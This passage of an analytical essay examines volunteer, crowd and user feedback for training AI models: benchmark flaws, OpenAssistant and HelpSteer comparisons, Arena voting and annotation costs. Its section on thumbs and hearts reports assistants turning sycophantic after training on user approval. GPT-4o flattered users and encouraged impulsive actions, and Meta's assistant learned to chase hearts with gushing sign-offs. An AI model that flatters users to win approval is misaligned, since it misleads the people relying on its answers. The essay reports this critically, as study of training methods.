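By 2025 NVIDIA itself had given up on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues' paper introducing HelpSteer3 calls it "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, partly because the top scores already exceed 95%. The benchmark's maths items also accidentally reveal which answer is correct, because the correct answer appears inside a formatting box while the wrong one follows the words "# Answer". A reward model that favours one of these formats can score very high or very low without judging the maths.

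This affects how far the volunteers' result can be trusted. Maths makes up half of the Reasoning category, where scores range from 54.9 to 90.7. Topic coverage might account for some of that spread, since the first HelpSteer had no category for maths or code. But HelpSteer2 also filtered out requests containing code and still scored 90.7. Without the Reasoning category, the averages are 88.1 for HelpSteer2, 76.7 for HH-RLHF, 75.5 for OpenAssistant and 69.9 for the first HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 still leads, and the volunteers' data still scores higher than the first HelpSteer, but it no longer scores higher than the crowdworkers' data.

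Another flaw is that GPT-4 decided which answer was better in part of Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues compared their best HelpSteer2-Preference model with one from the company Skywork, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. Theirs trailed by at most 2.2 points on items labelled by people, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on items labelled by GPT-4. This bias matters a great deal when comparing human feedback with AI feedback, but is less of a concern for the four datasets in the table because people supplied all their labels.

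### Adding errors on purpose

Volunteers may be somewhat less careful than vendor workers and so make more labeling mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by reversing a random share of the labels in four preference datasets and training reward models of several sizes on the result. They report that accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, although the models became less confident, as theory predicts for random flips.

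With 30% of labels reversed, models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out items. Guessing is right half the time, though, so even a model that had learned nothing would keep more than half of its peak accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF kept the least, 78.9%. NVIDIA notes that models trained on some older datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data, reach at most about 70% accuracy on held-out items. If this model's peak was 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, so it lost about 15 of the 20 percentage points it had gained over guessing.

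Reversing labels may have hurt HH-RLHF more because its labels were already noisy. If 30% of them were wrong, reversing 30% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 42%, leaving very little signal. The same model trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels kept 93.3% of its peak.

Volunteer projects with a modest error rate can tolerate some extra carelessness, as long as the mistakes are random. But real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult items, so a project could have acceptable overall accuracy and still produce a reward model that fails on the close calls in Chat-Hard.

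### OpenAssistant's own models

A reward model is an intermediate step in training an assistant. Kilcher and colleagues also trained complete assistants from several open base models and compared them with the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5.

| Model | Elo rating on chat questions | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
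| Falcon 40B, OpenAssistant and other instruction data | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B, supervised fine-tuning | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, after RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

An Elo rating summarises wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. The first Falcon model's 82-point lead over ChatGPT implies that it would win about 62% of the time. Yet it solved only 9% of the coding problems, against ChatGPT's 72%. The model evidently learned a pleasant way of answering from the volunteers' conversations, which fits users' reports that OpenAssistant's models sounded less robotic than commercial ones. It did not gain knowledge or skill that the base model lacked. The coding gap therefore partly reflects the difference between Falcon and OpenAI's base model, so it is weaker evidence of how the volunteers' feedback compares with OpenAI's.

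RLHF on the volunteers' rankings raised LLaMA's Elo rating by 89 points, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons against the version before RLHF, but it lowered the OpenAI Evals score by 0.01 and the coding score by a quarter. OpenAI had seen larger and more consistent gains, perhaps because its labellers ranked answers written by a model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people.

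NVIDIA's 2023 experiments complicate that explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on OpenAssistant's answers, then trained it directly on one of two sets of preferences. The model scored almost the same with OpenAssistant's rankings of human-written answers (6.98) as with HH-RLHF's choices between answers from another company's model (6.94), so the human-written answers were no worse to learn from. Neither set contained answers from the model being trained, and rankings of those might still work better than either.

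### A public dataset against 1.4 million private comparisons

Those scores come from MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. NVIDIA's main result was that a model trained on its new HelpSteer ratings beat Llama 2 70B Chat, Meta's assistant built on the same base model. Meta had used 27,540 private instruction examples and 1.4 million private comparisons to train it.

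| How Llama 2 70B was trained | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAssistant answers only | 6.29 |
| The same, then direct training on OpenAssistant rankings | 6.98 |
| The same, then RLHF with HH-RLHF | 7.21 |
| SteerLM with OpenAssistant ratings | 6.90 |
| SteerLM with HelpSteer ratings | 7.36 |
| SteerLM with both | 7.54 |
| Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, private data | 6.86 |

SteerLM, NVIDIA's alternative to RLHF, first trains a model to predict ratings and uses it to score every training answer. It then trains the assistant to write answers that match given scores. In use, the prompt specifies top scores for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities.

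The model trained on 37,120 openly released ratings plus volunteers' conversations scored higher than Meta's model, which was trained with 1.4 million unreleased comparisons. The model trained only on OpenAssistant data scored 6.98, also slightly higher than Meta's. There are several reasons not to take these results at face value.

GPT-4's marks were unreliable because 13 of the 30 reference answers it used for maths, reasoning and coding were wrong, as NVIDIA later found. A stronger judge with corrected answers lowered both marks but still put NVIDIA's model ahead, at 6.57 to 6.01 for Meta's. The two models were effectively tied on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers without knowing which model wrote them. In March 2024, NVIDIA's model had an Elo rating of 1076 there and Meta's had 1082. In NVIDIA's own test, 12 volunteers with a background in computing or a related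 field preferred its model 57.5% of the time, but they judged only the answers to the 80 opening questions. Meta had also trained its model for safety, which MT-Bench does not measure.

A tie would still be a remarkable result for public data, though not a victory. It is hard to tell from the headline numbers how much the volunteers contributed, because the move from 6.98 to 7.54 changed the training method as well as the data. The three SteerLM rows are a better comparison. Starting from 6.29, OpenAssistant's ratings added 0.61 points, HelpSteer's added 1.07, and both together added 1.25. The volunteers' ratings thus produced more than half as much improvement as the vendor's, and still helped when combined with them. All of NVIDIA's models in the table were also trained to answer using OpenAssistant's conversations, so the volunteers wrote the instruction data behind all of these results.

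### When volunteers' answers fell behind

A year later, a mostly machine-written dataset produced better results than volunteers' answers. When NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on OpenAssistant, the model scored 6.75 on MT-Bench under the stronger judge. The same base model scored 7.96 after fine-tuning on Daring Anteater, a collection of 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them machine-written. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, the model scored 13.9 with OpenAssistant and 32.9 with Daring Anteater. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the inconsistent quality of the volunteers' answers. Daring Anteater was also larger, and most of its answers came from a model with 340 billion parameters, so many of them may have been better than what an unpaid person would write in ten minutes.

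Adding a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 raised the OpenAssistant version from 6.75 to 7.44 and the Daring Anteater version from 7.96 to 8.28. Good preference data therefore helped the weaker OpenAssistant version more, but did not make up for its poorer instruction data.

The version that scored 8.28 on MT-Bench narrowly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 8.16. Meta had used about 10 million examples for the same stage of training, roughly a hundred times as many as NVIDIA. This is strong evidence that a small released dataset can replace a huge private one, though NVIDIA also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of the model to keep, and this version trailed Meta's on two other chat tests. The result isn't evidence that volunteers could supply such data, because the data came from vendor ratings and machine-written conversations.

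Wang, Ivison and colleagues, in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), trained the same LLaMA models on each of 12 instruction datasets and found that no single dataset was best at everything. They had GPT-4 judge the models' chat answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter version trained on OpenAssistant won about 58% of the time, compared with about 14% for the version trained on Databricks employees' answers and about 70% for the one trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The OpenAssistant volunteers' data was far more useful for training chat models than the employees' data, but the commercial model's answers were more useful still.

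In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. People rated its answers as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65% of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43%. About three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Contributors to these sites wrote for free but did not know their work would go into a dataset, so it is not volunteer data in the strict sense. The researchers also selected the examples carefully and wrote 200 themselves. *LIMA* suggests that a crowd can supply excellent instruction data if experts choose from a very large pool. OpenAssistant offered much less choice, with two answers to most messages.

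### Better reward models, worse assistants

NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer3 gives reason not to assume that the dataset with the best reward model will also produce the best assistant. The researchers replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench, in which the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single wrong word, and length and formatting vary independently of correctness. They then used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with reinforcement learning, and evaluated the resulting assistants on Arena Hard, which uses an AI judge on 500 difficult requests.

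| Data behind the reward model | RM-Bench | Assistant's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer2 and its preferences | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| No further training | – | 62.4 |

The best reward model produced the weakest of the three trained assistants. One possible cause is that each assistant was trained on requests from its reward model's own dataset, so the weakest one was trained on requests in languages other than English before being tested mostly on English ones. Another possible cause is a bias towards long answers. When the worse answer was longer than the better one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A reward model that favours long answers trains an assistant to write them, and an AI judge may favour them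 too. In that case, the 87.0 partly reflects a bias shared by the reward model and the judge.

The volunteers' score of 79.1 on RewardBench is therefore a poor basis for predicting how good an assistant trained on their preferences would be. These later experiments also have a more basic problem as evidence about substitution. The 2023 and early 2024 assistants started from base models, whereas this one started from an assistant that Meta had already trained on its private data. The experiment shows what open feedback can add to proprietary feedback, but not whether it could replace it.

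### Did models become the substitute?

While volunteers and vendors were collecting human judgements, other groups used a model to generate them. UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, used GPT-4 to rate answers to tens of thousands of requests. NVIDIA's researchers object that such data can be only as accurate as GPT-4, which scores 86.0% on RewardBench, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer answers resembling its own. Scores in their own table partly counter the first objection. Two reward models with only 8 billion parameters, whose training included GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8 and 87.1, compared with 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Models trained on such data can evidently outscore GPT-4 on this test, although the test has a known bias towards GPT-4's opinions. Even with that bias, both small models scored lower on Chat-Hard than the HelpSteer2 model, which was trained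 on human ratings.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, went further and used no preference labels from people or from a stronger judge. Their method makes pairs in which the better answer is known in advance:

1. A model answers a real user's request.
2. It then invents a similar but different request and writes a good answer to that.
3. The second answer becomes the "worse" answer to the original request.
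4. The model being trained judges each pair up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning, and the researchers keep one explanation that led to the right verdict.
5. They train the model on these explanations and repeat the process with the improved version.

Suppose the original request is for a vegetarian lasagne recipe. The model might invent a request for a vegetarian moussaka and answer that well. Because the moussaka recipe is for the wrong dish, the lasagne recipe should be preferred, and nobody has to read either one to know this.

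On RewardBench, training on artificial preference pairs worked about as well as training on human labels from a vendor. Five rounds of training on the artificial pairs raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's score as a judge from 75.4 to 88.3. The same kind of judge trained on HelpSteer2's human labels scored 85.6, and a conventional reward model trained on those labels scored 88.8.

The self-taught model gained 13 points on RewardBench, but less on tests where people decide the right answer. Its agreement with human judgements on MT-Bench answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and its accuracy on HelpSteer2's held-out labels rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. This makes sense, because the method teaches a model to notice when an answer misses the request, but teaches it much less about which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

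Skywork's first collection mixed human and machine judgements and included HelpSteer2 itself. When NVIDIA trained the same Llama model on several datasets, the model scored 73.6 on RM-Bench with the Skywork collection and 77.3 with only the human preferences for HelpSteer2's answers. Evidently, adding machine-labelled data to good human data can make the resulting model worse. But NVIDIA was testing a rival's product, and Skywork's next collection did much better. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people verify a limited set of preferences, then had models apply those people's guidance to a much larger pool. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting 26 million pairs scored about 93% on RM-Bench.

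The fully open training recipes support the same conclusion. Tülu 3's preference labels, like most of its instruction data, came from models. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data in November 2025, and built many of the model's preference pairs without a judge. It took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is usually better.

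Most open developers ended up using models as the substitute for proprietary human feedback, and volunteers' datasets became a small ingredient or dropped out altogether. By 2026, volunteers' existing preference data was clearly behind. OpenAssistant's score of 79.1 on RewardBench is at least 16 points below the leading reward models, and HelpSteer3 did not include OpenAssistant among the datasets it used to retrain models for comparison. Part of that gap comes from newer base models, and these experiments did not test how well volunteers would judge current answers. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, human labels could still beat AI labels on helpfulness when the budget was large enough.

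Much AI feedback still depends indirectly on proprietary human feedback. The self-taught judge began as Llama 3 70B Instruct, which already scored 75.4 because Meta had trained it on private data. GPT-4 could label UltraFeedback because OpenAI had paid people to teach it what a good answer looks like. Developers who use these models benefit from that work and pay only to run them, subject to the providers' restrictions on training competing models.

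With machine labels, people still have to write the questions. The self-taught judge needed 20,582 human-written requests, which Meta's researchers took from real conversations in WildChat.

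## Deployed systems: feedback given by ordinary users

The requests used to train Meta's self-taught judge came from people using a free chatbot, not doing a labelling task. Feedback from ordinary use takes three main forms.

| Form | Examples | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat logs | ShareGPT, WildChat, ShareLM | Users' requests and a model's answers | Usually, any direct judgement of the answers |
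| Side-by-side votes | Chatbot Arena, compar:IA | Which of two answers a user preferred | The reason for the choice |
| Reactions inside a product | Thumbs up or down in ChatGPT | Whether a user liked one answer | The opinion of everyone who didn't click |

### Shared chat logs

ShareGPT was a browser plugin for publishing ChatGPT conversations. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the plugin gathered over 400,000 conversations, of which 90,000 became a public dataset before the service closed. Users chose which conversations to share, so the collection probably favours ones they found impressive or funny.

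*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. In just over a year it collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from some 205,000 IP addresses. The average user message was 296 tokens long, compared with 33 in OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote the messages. A few very long messages raise WildChat's average, but the gap fits the idea that real users, unlike volunteers, have documents to paste in.

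In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, however, 62% of requests were for creative writing or similar help and only 7% were for code. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, revealed a cluster of people writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A moderation program flagged 6% of user messages as toxic, compared with 0.5% in OpenAssistant, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024 because of huge spikes of irregular traffic after that. Free access is also expensive to provide, and the GPT-4 service went offline for several months in 2023 because of its budget.

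Only the requests in the WildChat logs are human-written, since ChatGPT wrote the answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on WildChat, and the resulting model scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.26 for Meta's chat version. This is evidence that ChatGPT's answers are good training material, so it supports AI feedback more than human feedback.

ShareLM comes closest to volunteer data, because people install its browser extension to contribute. It records their chats on several platforms and waits 24 hours before uploading them, so users can delete anything private. They can also give a thumbs up or down and add their age, gender and country. The collection holds over 2.3 million conversations, but most came from existing datasets such as WildChat, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the extension has few users.

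### Complaints as labels

Users' replies in chat logs can contain feedback on the previous answer, such as when a user says that the code still crashes. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 user replies from WildChat. About 82% contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

The researchers then sorted replies into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones and trained reward models on the remaining 186,000 examples. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the 93.9 of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model trained on vendor preferences. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the model trained on users' replies scored 69.7 and NVIDIA's scored 47.8, slightly worse than guessing.

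Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about answers that are long but wrong. This is plausible, since a user who has just run the code knows whether it works, while a labeller may only have read it. But their model was also built on a newer base model, and an AI model assigned the labels, so some of the labelling model's judgement may have entered the data.

Reward models were consistently better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. This is good evidence for collecting data from a large crowd rather than a few prolific contributors.

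Complaints about refusals produced wrong labels, because users who ask for something harmful often object when the model rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, their smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on items where refusing was right, although it rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests. Shen and colleagues had found that reward models tolerate many random errors, but a few hundred errors in the same direction can evidently do far more damage.

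### Side-by-side votes

Chatbot Arena, an academic project that later became a company, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn all the votes into a ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English.

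The French government launched a similar site, compar:IA, in October 2024 to collect feedback in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe how it works:

1. The user ticks a consent box and writes a request. The site suggests some, but users take up the suggestions for less than 6% of requests.
2. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user can continue the conversation.
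3. The user reacts to individual messages or votes on the conversation as a whole.
4. The site names the models and estimates how much electricity they used.

compar:IA requires no account and offers no pay, points or badges. By 7 February 2026, its more than 300,000 visitors had written over 600,000 requests and cast over 250,000 votes on 104 models. That is an average of less than one vote per visitor, whereas the average OpenAssistant volunteer completed 46 tasks.

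About 89% of the requests are in French. If the votes have a similar mix, the site has collected over 200,000 French preferences, while NVIDIA bought 8,063 across 13 languages. Ordinary users can therefore provide more preferences than a vendor in a language other than English.

The site collects no information on age, occupation or education, so it is much harder to say who these users are or how well they judge. Schools and universities use it heavily, and the two largest categories of request are science and technology (18%) and education (14%). A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, so students could come to dominate the data. Users also know that the site may publish their conversations, which discourages questions about confidential work. An automatic check for personal information also removes 5% of conversations.

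Termignon and colleagues did not compare the votes with expert judgements. They warn that users may favour long, confident answers with emojis, react to how fast a model responds, and vote without reading both answers.

### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues tested Arena's votes by asking graduate students to judge 160 of the same battles. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts with a search engine. GPT-4 Turbo was in every battle and usually won, so even careless judges would often have agreed. The last column shows the agreement expected by chance, estimated from how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

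| Opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Chiang and colleagues read the agreement rates as validating the votes, but the rates are less impressive when compared with chance. In the first row, the voters did no better than chance. The chance estimate ignores ties, which would lower it, so the voters probably did somewhat better than this comparison suggests. The sample is also small. Even with these caveats, the test is weak support for the quality of individual votes. The researchers attribute the gap between voters and experts mainly to users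 who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

*VisionArena* (2024) gives a fairer comparison for models that read images, because its battles cover many pairs of models. On these requests, ordinary users agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with one another. The rates were 72% and 77% excluding ties, and 56% and 59% including them.

Arena's founders expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts people who visit Arena to test models with WildChat's users, who want to get something done, so Arena requests are shorter and include more odd cases than WildChat's. Open voting can also be manipulated.

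### Estimating how carefully each user judges

A vendor can test its workers with questions whose answers it knows, but a chatbot company can't control what its users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for the screens on which ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better:

1. The company generates the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other.
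2. Experts label a few dozen examples to establish how often a careful judge prefers the stronger model.
3. The company records how often each user chooses the stronger model.
4. An algorithm of the same type as Dawid and Skene's alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users.
5. The company discards the least attentive users' votes and trains on the rest.

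The method assumes that a user picks the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the careful judge's rate and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. Unlike Dawid and Skene's clinicians, the users don't have to judge the same items, so the method works when everyone asks their own questions.

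Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation of 400 users, who each chose between two answers 50 times. A reward model made the careful choices, and the careless ones were random. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on those users' choices. The trained model beat its starting version 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the requests and the mix of users, compared with 58% to 67% when they trained on everyone's choices. Filtering didn't help when the same model wrote both answers, because they could no longer tell careful users from careless ones.

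All the users were simulated, and they were careless in exactly the way the method assumes. Real users might look careless because they have unusual tastes or ask easy questions that both models answer well. An attentive user who prefers flattery would pass the method's check for carelessness.

The method also needs a long record of each user. Over 50 choices, a careful user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Arena's users had cast fewer than three votes each on average by January 2024, and compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers. A company whose customers log in every day is much better placed to use the method.

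### Thumbs, hearts and flattery

A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, so it depends on what the user expects. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how fast expectations change, using 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models. Across 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters started with higher standards. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change in 2024. Old comparisons therefore remain more meaningful than old thumbs-up ratings, and a project that pools ratings from different years should adjust for the date.

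Reactions are also rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one answer in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with helpfulness and safety reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. In tests on randomly chosen users, giving the hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

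The assistant's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often leave a heart when they end a friendly conversation, so when training put too much weight on hearts, the model learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!". The hearts also penalized justified refusals, as the complaints in WildChat did.

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

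OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The account calls this an early assessment and doesn't measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

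Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. Users' approval is a poor check on a model trained on users' approval, because the check will share any bias in the training data.

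### Who receives Arena's votes

Arena's users give feedback for free, but much of it goes to large companies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. A company that runs its own models sees every request Arena sends them, but a developer whose models run on someone else's servers can ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving those models. Companies with many models on the site also collect more data, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models there in the run-up to Llama 4.

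"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the value of Arena data by training a small model on three data mixtures. The model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the requests in Arena Hard when trained without Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. The gain seems to be specific to the kinds of requests Arena's users make. Those requests also recur, and about 7% of the ones from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

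Arena replied that any developer may test unreleased models and that large laboratories submit more of them because they build more. It said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Arena also objected that Arena Hard involves no human votes, so the experiment does not show a gain in the real rankings. That is correct, but it doesn't undermine the point that the data is useful for training.

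The two sides also report different shares of the data for open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena's figure of 40.9% includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Singh and colleagues count those models separately, at 29.7%, and adding them to the fully open models gives 38.6%.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own site. But in its reply, Arena did not dispute the difference between full access and 20%, which matters most here. A public voting site can widen the gap between large companies and everyone else, even when voters think of it as a community project.

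### The advantage of owning the product

Meta's training set for hearts had a million examples, 100,000 of them with a heart. At one heart per thousand answers, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million answers, or fewer if Meta used some hearts more than once. At that rate, WildChat's 2.6 million exchanges would have yielded about 2,600 hearts.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had received one answer a week and reacted as rarely as Meta's users, OpenAI would have collected 500,000 reactions a week, more than the 461,292 quality ratings that OpenAssistant's volunteers produced over the whole project.

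The company's feedback is also about its current models, which Lambert considers the most useful kind, and it keeps arriving without anyone having to recruit or motivate contributors. The company can use accounts to follow one person's judgements over months. It can also release two versions to random groups of users and see which they prefer, as Meta did. A volunteer project could copy the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the voting screen, but it would need its own popular assistant to get the other advantages.

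Even so, a company needs other feedback, such as paid annotators' judgements, to keep the pursuit of users' approval in check. Volunteers who follow written guidelines and check facts could provide some of this feedback, even for a project without 500 million users.

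## Market records: what companies pay for human feedback

Companies with hundreds of millions of users still pay annotators for judgements. The cost of one usable item depends on how much the annotators earn, how long they take, how many of them judge each item, and how many items survive checking:

cost per item kept = wage × time per judgement × judgements per item ÷ share of items kept

The table applies this formula to four kinds of work. The three higher wages are close to what vendors pay or recruiters advertise, and everything else is an assumption.

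| Item | Wage per hour | Time | Judgements per item | Share kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker's choice between two answers | $15 | 2 minutes | 1 | 100% | $0.50 |
| The same choice, checked by a vendor | $30 | 5 minutes | 4 | 90% | $11 |
| A choice between two physics answers | $170 | 15 minutes | 3 | 90% | $142 |
| A software engineer's scoring checklist | $120 | 10 hours | 1 | 80% | $1,500 |

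In the vendor's case, a single judgement costs $2.50, and extra opinions and discarded items add about $8.60. Checking therefore adds far more to the cost than the higher wage does. These figures cover only labour. A vendor that pays two thirds of its revenue to its workers charges 1.5 times its labour cost, so it would charge about $17 for $11 of labour.

### What OpenAssistant's work would have cost

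OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks. At five minutes each, that is roughly 52,000 hours of work, which would have cost $780,000 at $15 an hour. The five-minute figure is the weakest assumption, because marking a message as spam takes seconds while researching a good answer can take half an hour.

| Assumptions | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes per task, $10 an hour | 20,800 | $210,000 |
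| 10 minutes for each of the 153,000 released human-written messages, 1 minute for every other task, $15 an hour | 33,300 | $500,000 |
| 5 minutes per task, $15 an hour | 52,100 | $780,000 |
| 5 minutes per task, $30 an hour, plus a vendor's markup | 52,100 | $2.3 million |
| 10 minutes per task, $30 an hour, plus a vendor's markup | 104,200 | $4.7 million |

A buyer would probably have paid between half a million and a few million dollars for the same hours, excluding the organisers' own work and the servers. This estimate doesn't measure what the data is worth, since a buyer would not have ordered 52,000 opening prompts that nobody answered.

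Kandpal and Raffel argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers should spend more on compensating the people who produce training data than on any other part of a model. On that view, OpenAssistant's volunteers donated labour worth about $780,000.

### What the laboratories spend

Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, which sells human data, estimated that each of the leading AI companies was spending around $1 billion a year on such data by June 2025 (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). If Lord is right, $780,000 would have covered about seven hours of one company's spending, and even the highest estimate in the table would have covered less than two days.

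Lord has an interest in making the market look large, so the figure needs checking. The Verge's report *Feeding the machine* gives a higher one. It cites investors and industry insiders who put total spending in 2025 at over $10 billion, most of it from about five companies, which would be closer to $2 billion each.

The vendors' revenues fit Lord's estimate better. Scale AI expected $2 billion in 2025, Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion the year before, and Mercor made less than $614 million in 2025. Handshake's $150 million a year brings the total to about $4 billion. Surge probably grew in 2025, and the total leaves out dozens of smaller vendors and the laboratories' own teams. But it includes Scale's software and government work, and it counts some money twice because vendors sometimes buy from one another. Spending of about $1 billion per company in 2025 is therefore plausible,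 though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. But they compare major labelling companies' revenue from all customers with the cost of the final training runs of six models. The computing cost excludes experiments, failed runs and hardware purchases.

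With those costs included, the ratio reverses. The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion that Lord describes, human data cost about a quarter as much as training. Spending on computing has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

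Zhu and Kang's argument is stronger for small teams, which can start from someone else's model. They describe SkyRL-SQL, a project that used $360 of computing and 600 examples to train a model to write database queries. If people had been paid $100 per example, which is a guess, the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Even at $10 each, they would have cost 17 times as much as the computing. A donated dataset would remove most of the cost for a team like this.

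### Mercor and its competitors

Mercor publishes the clearest information on where the market is heading, and a leaked financial document adds the figures. The company began in 2023 by recruiting software engineers for startups. When Scale asked it for 1,200 engineers in early 2024, the founders noticed the demand and soon began selling directly to AI labs.

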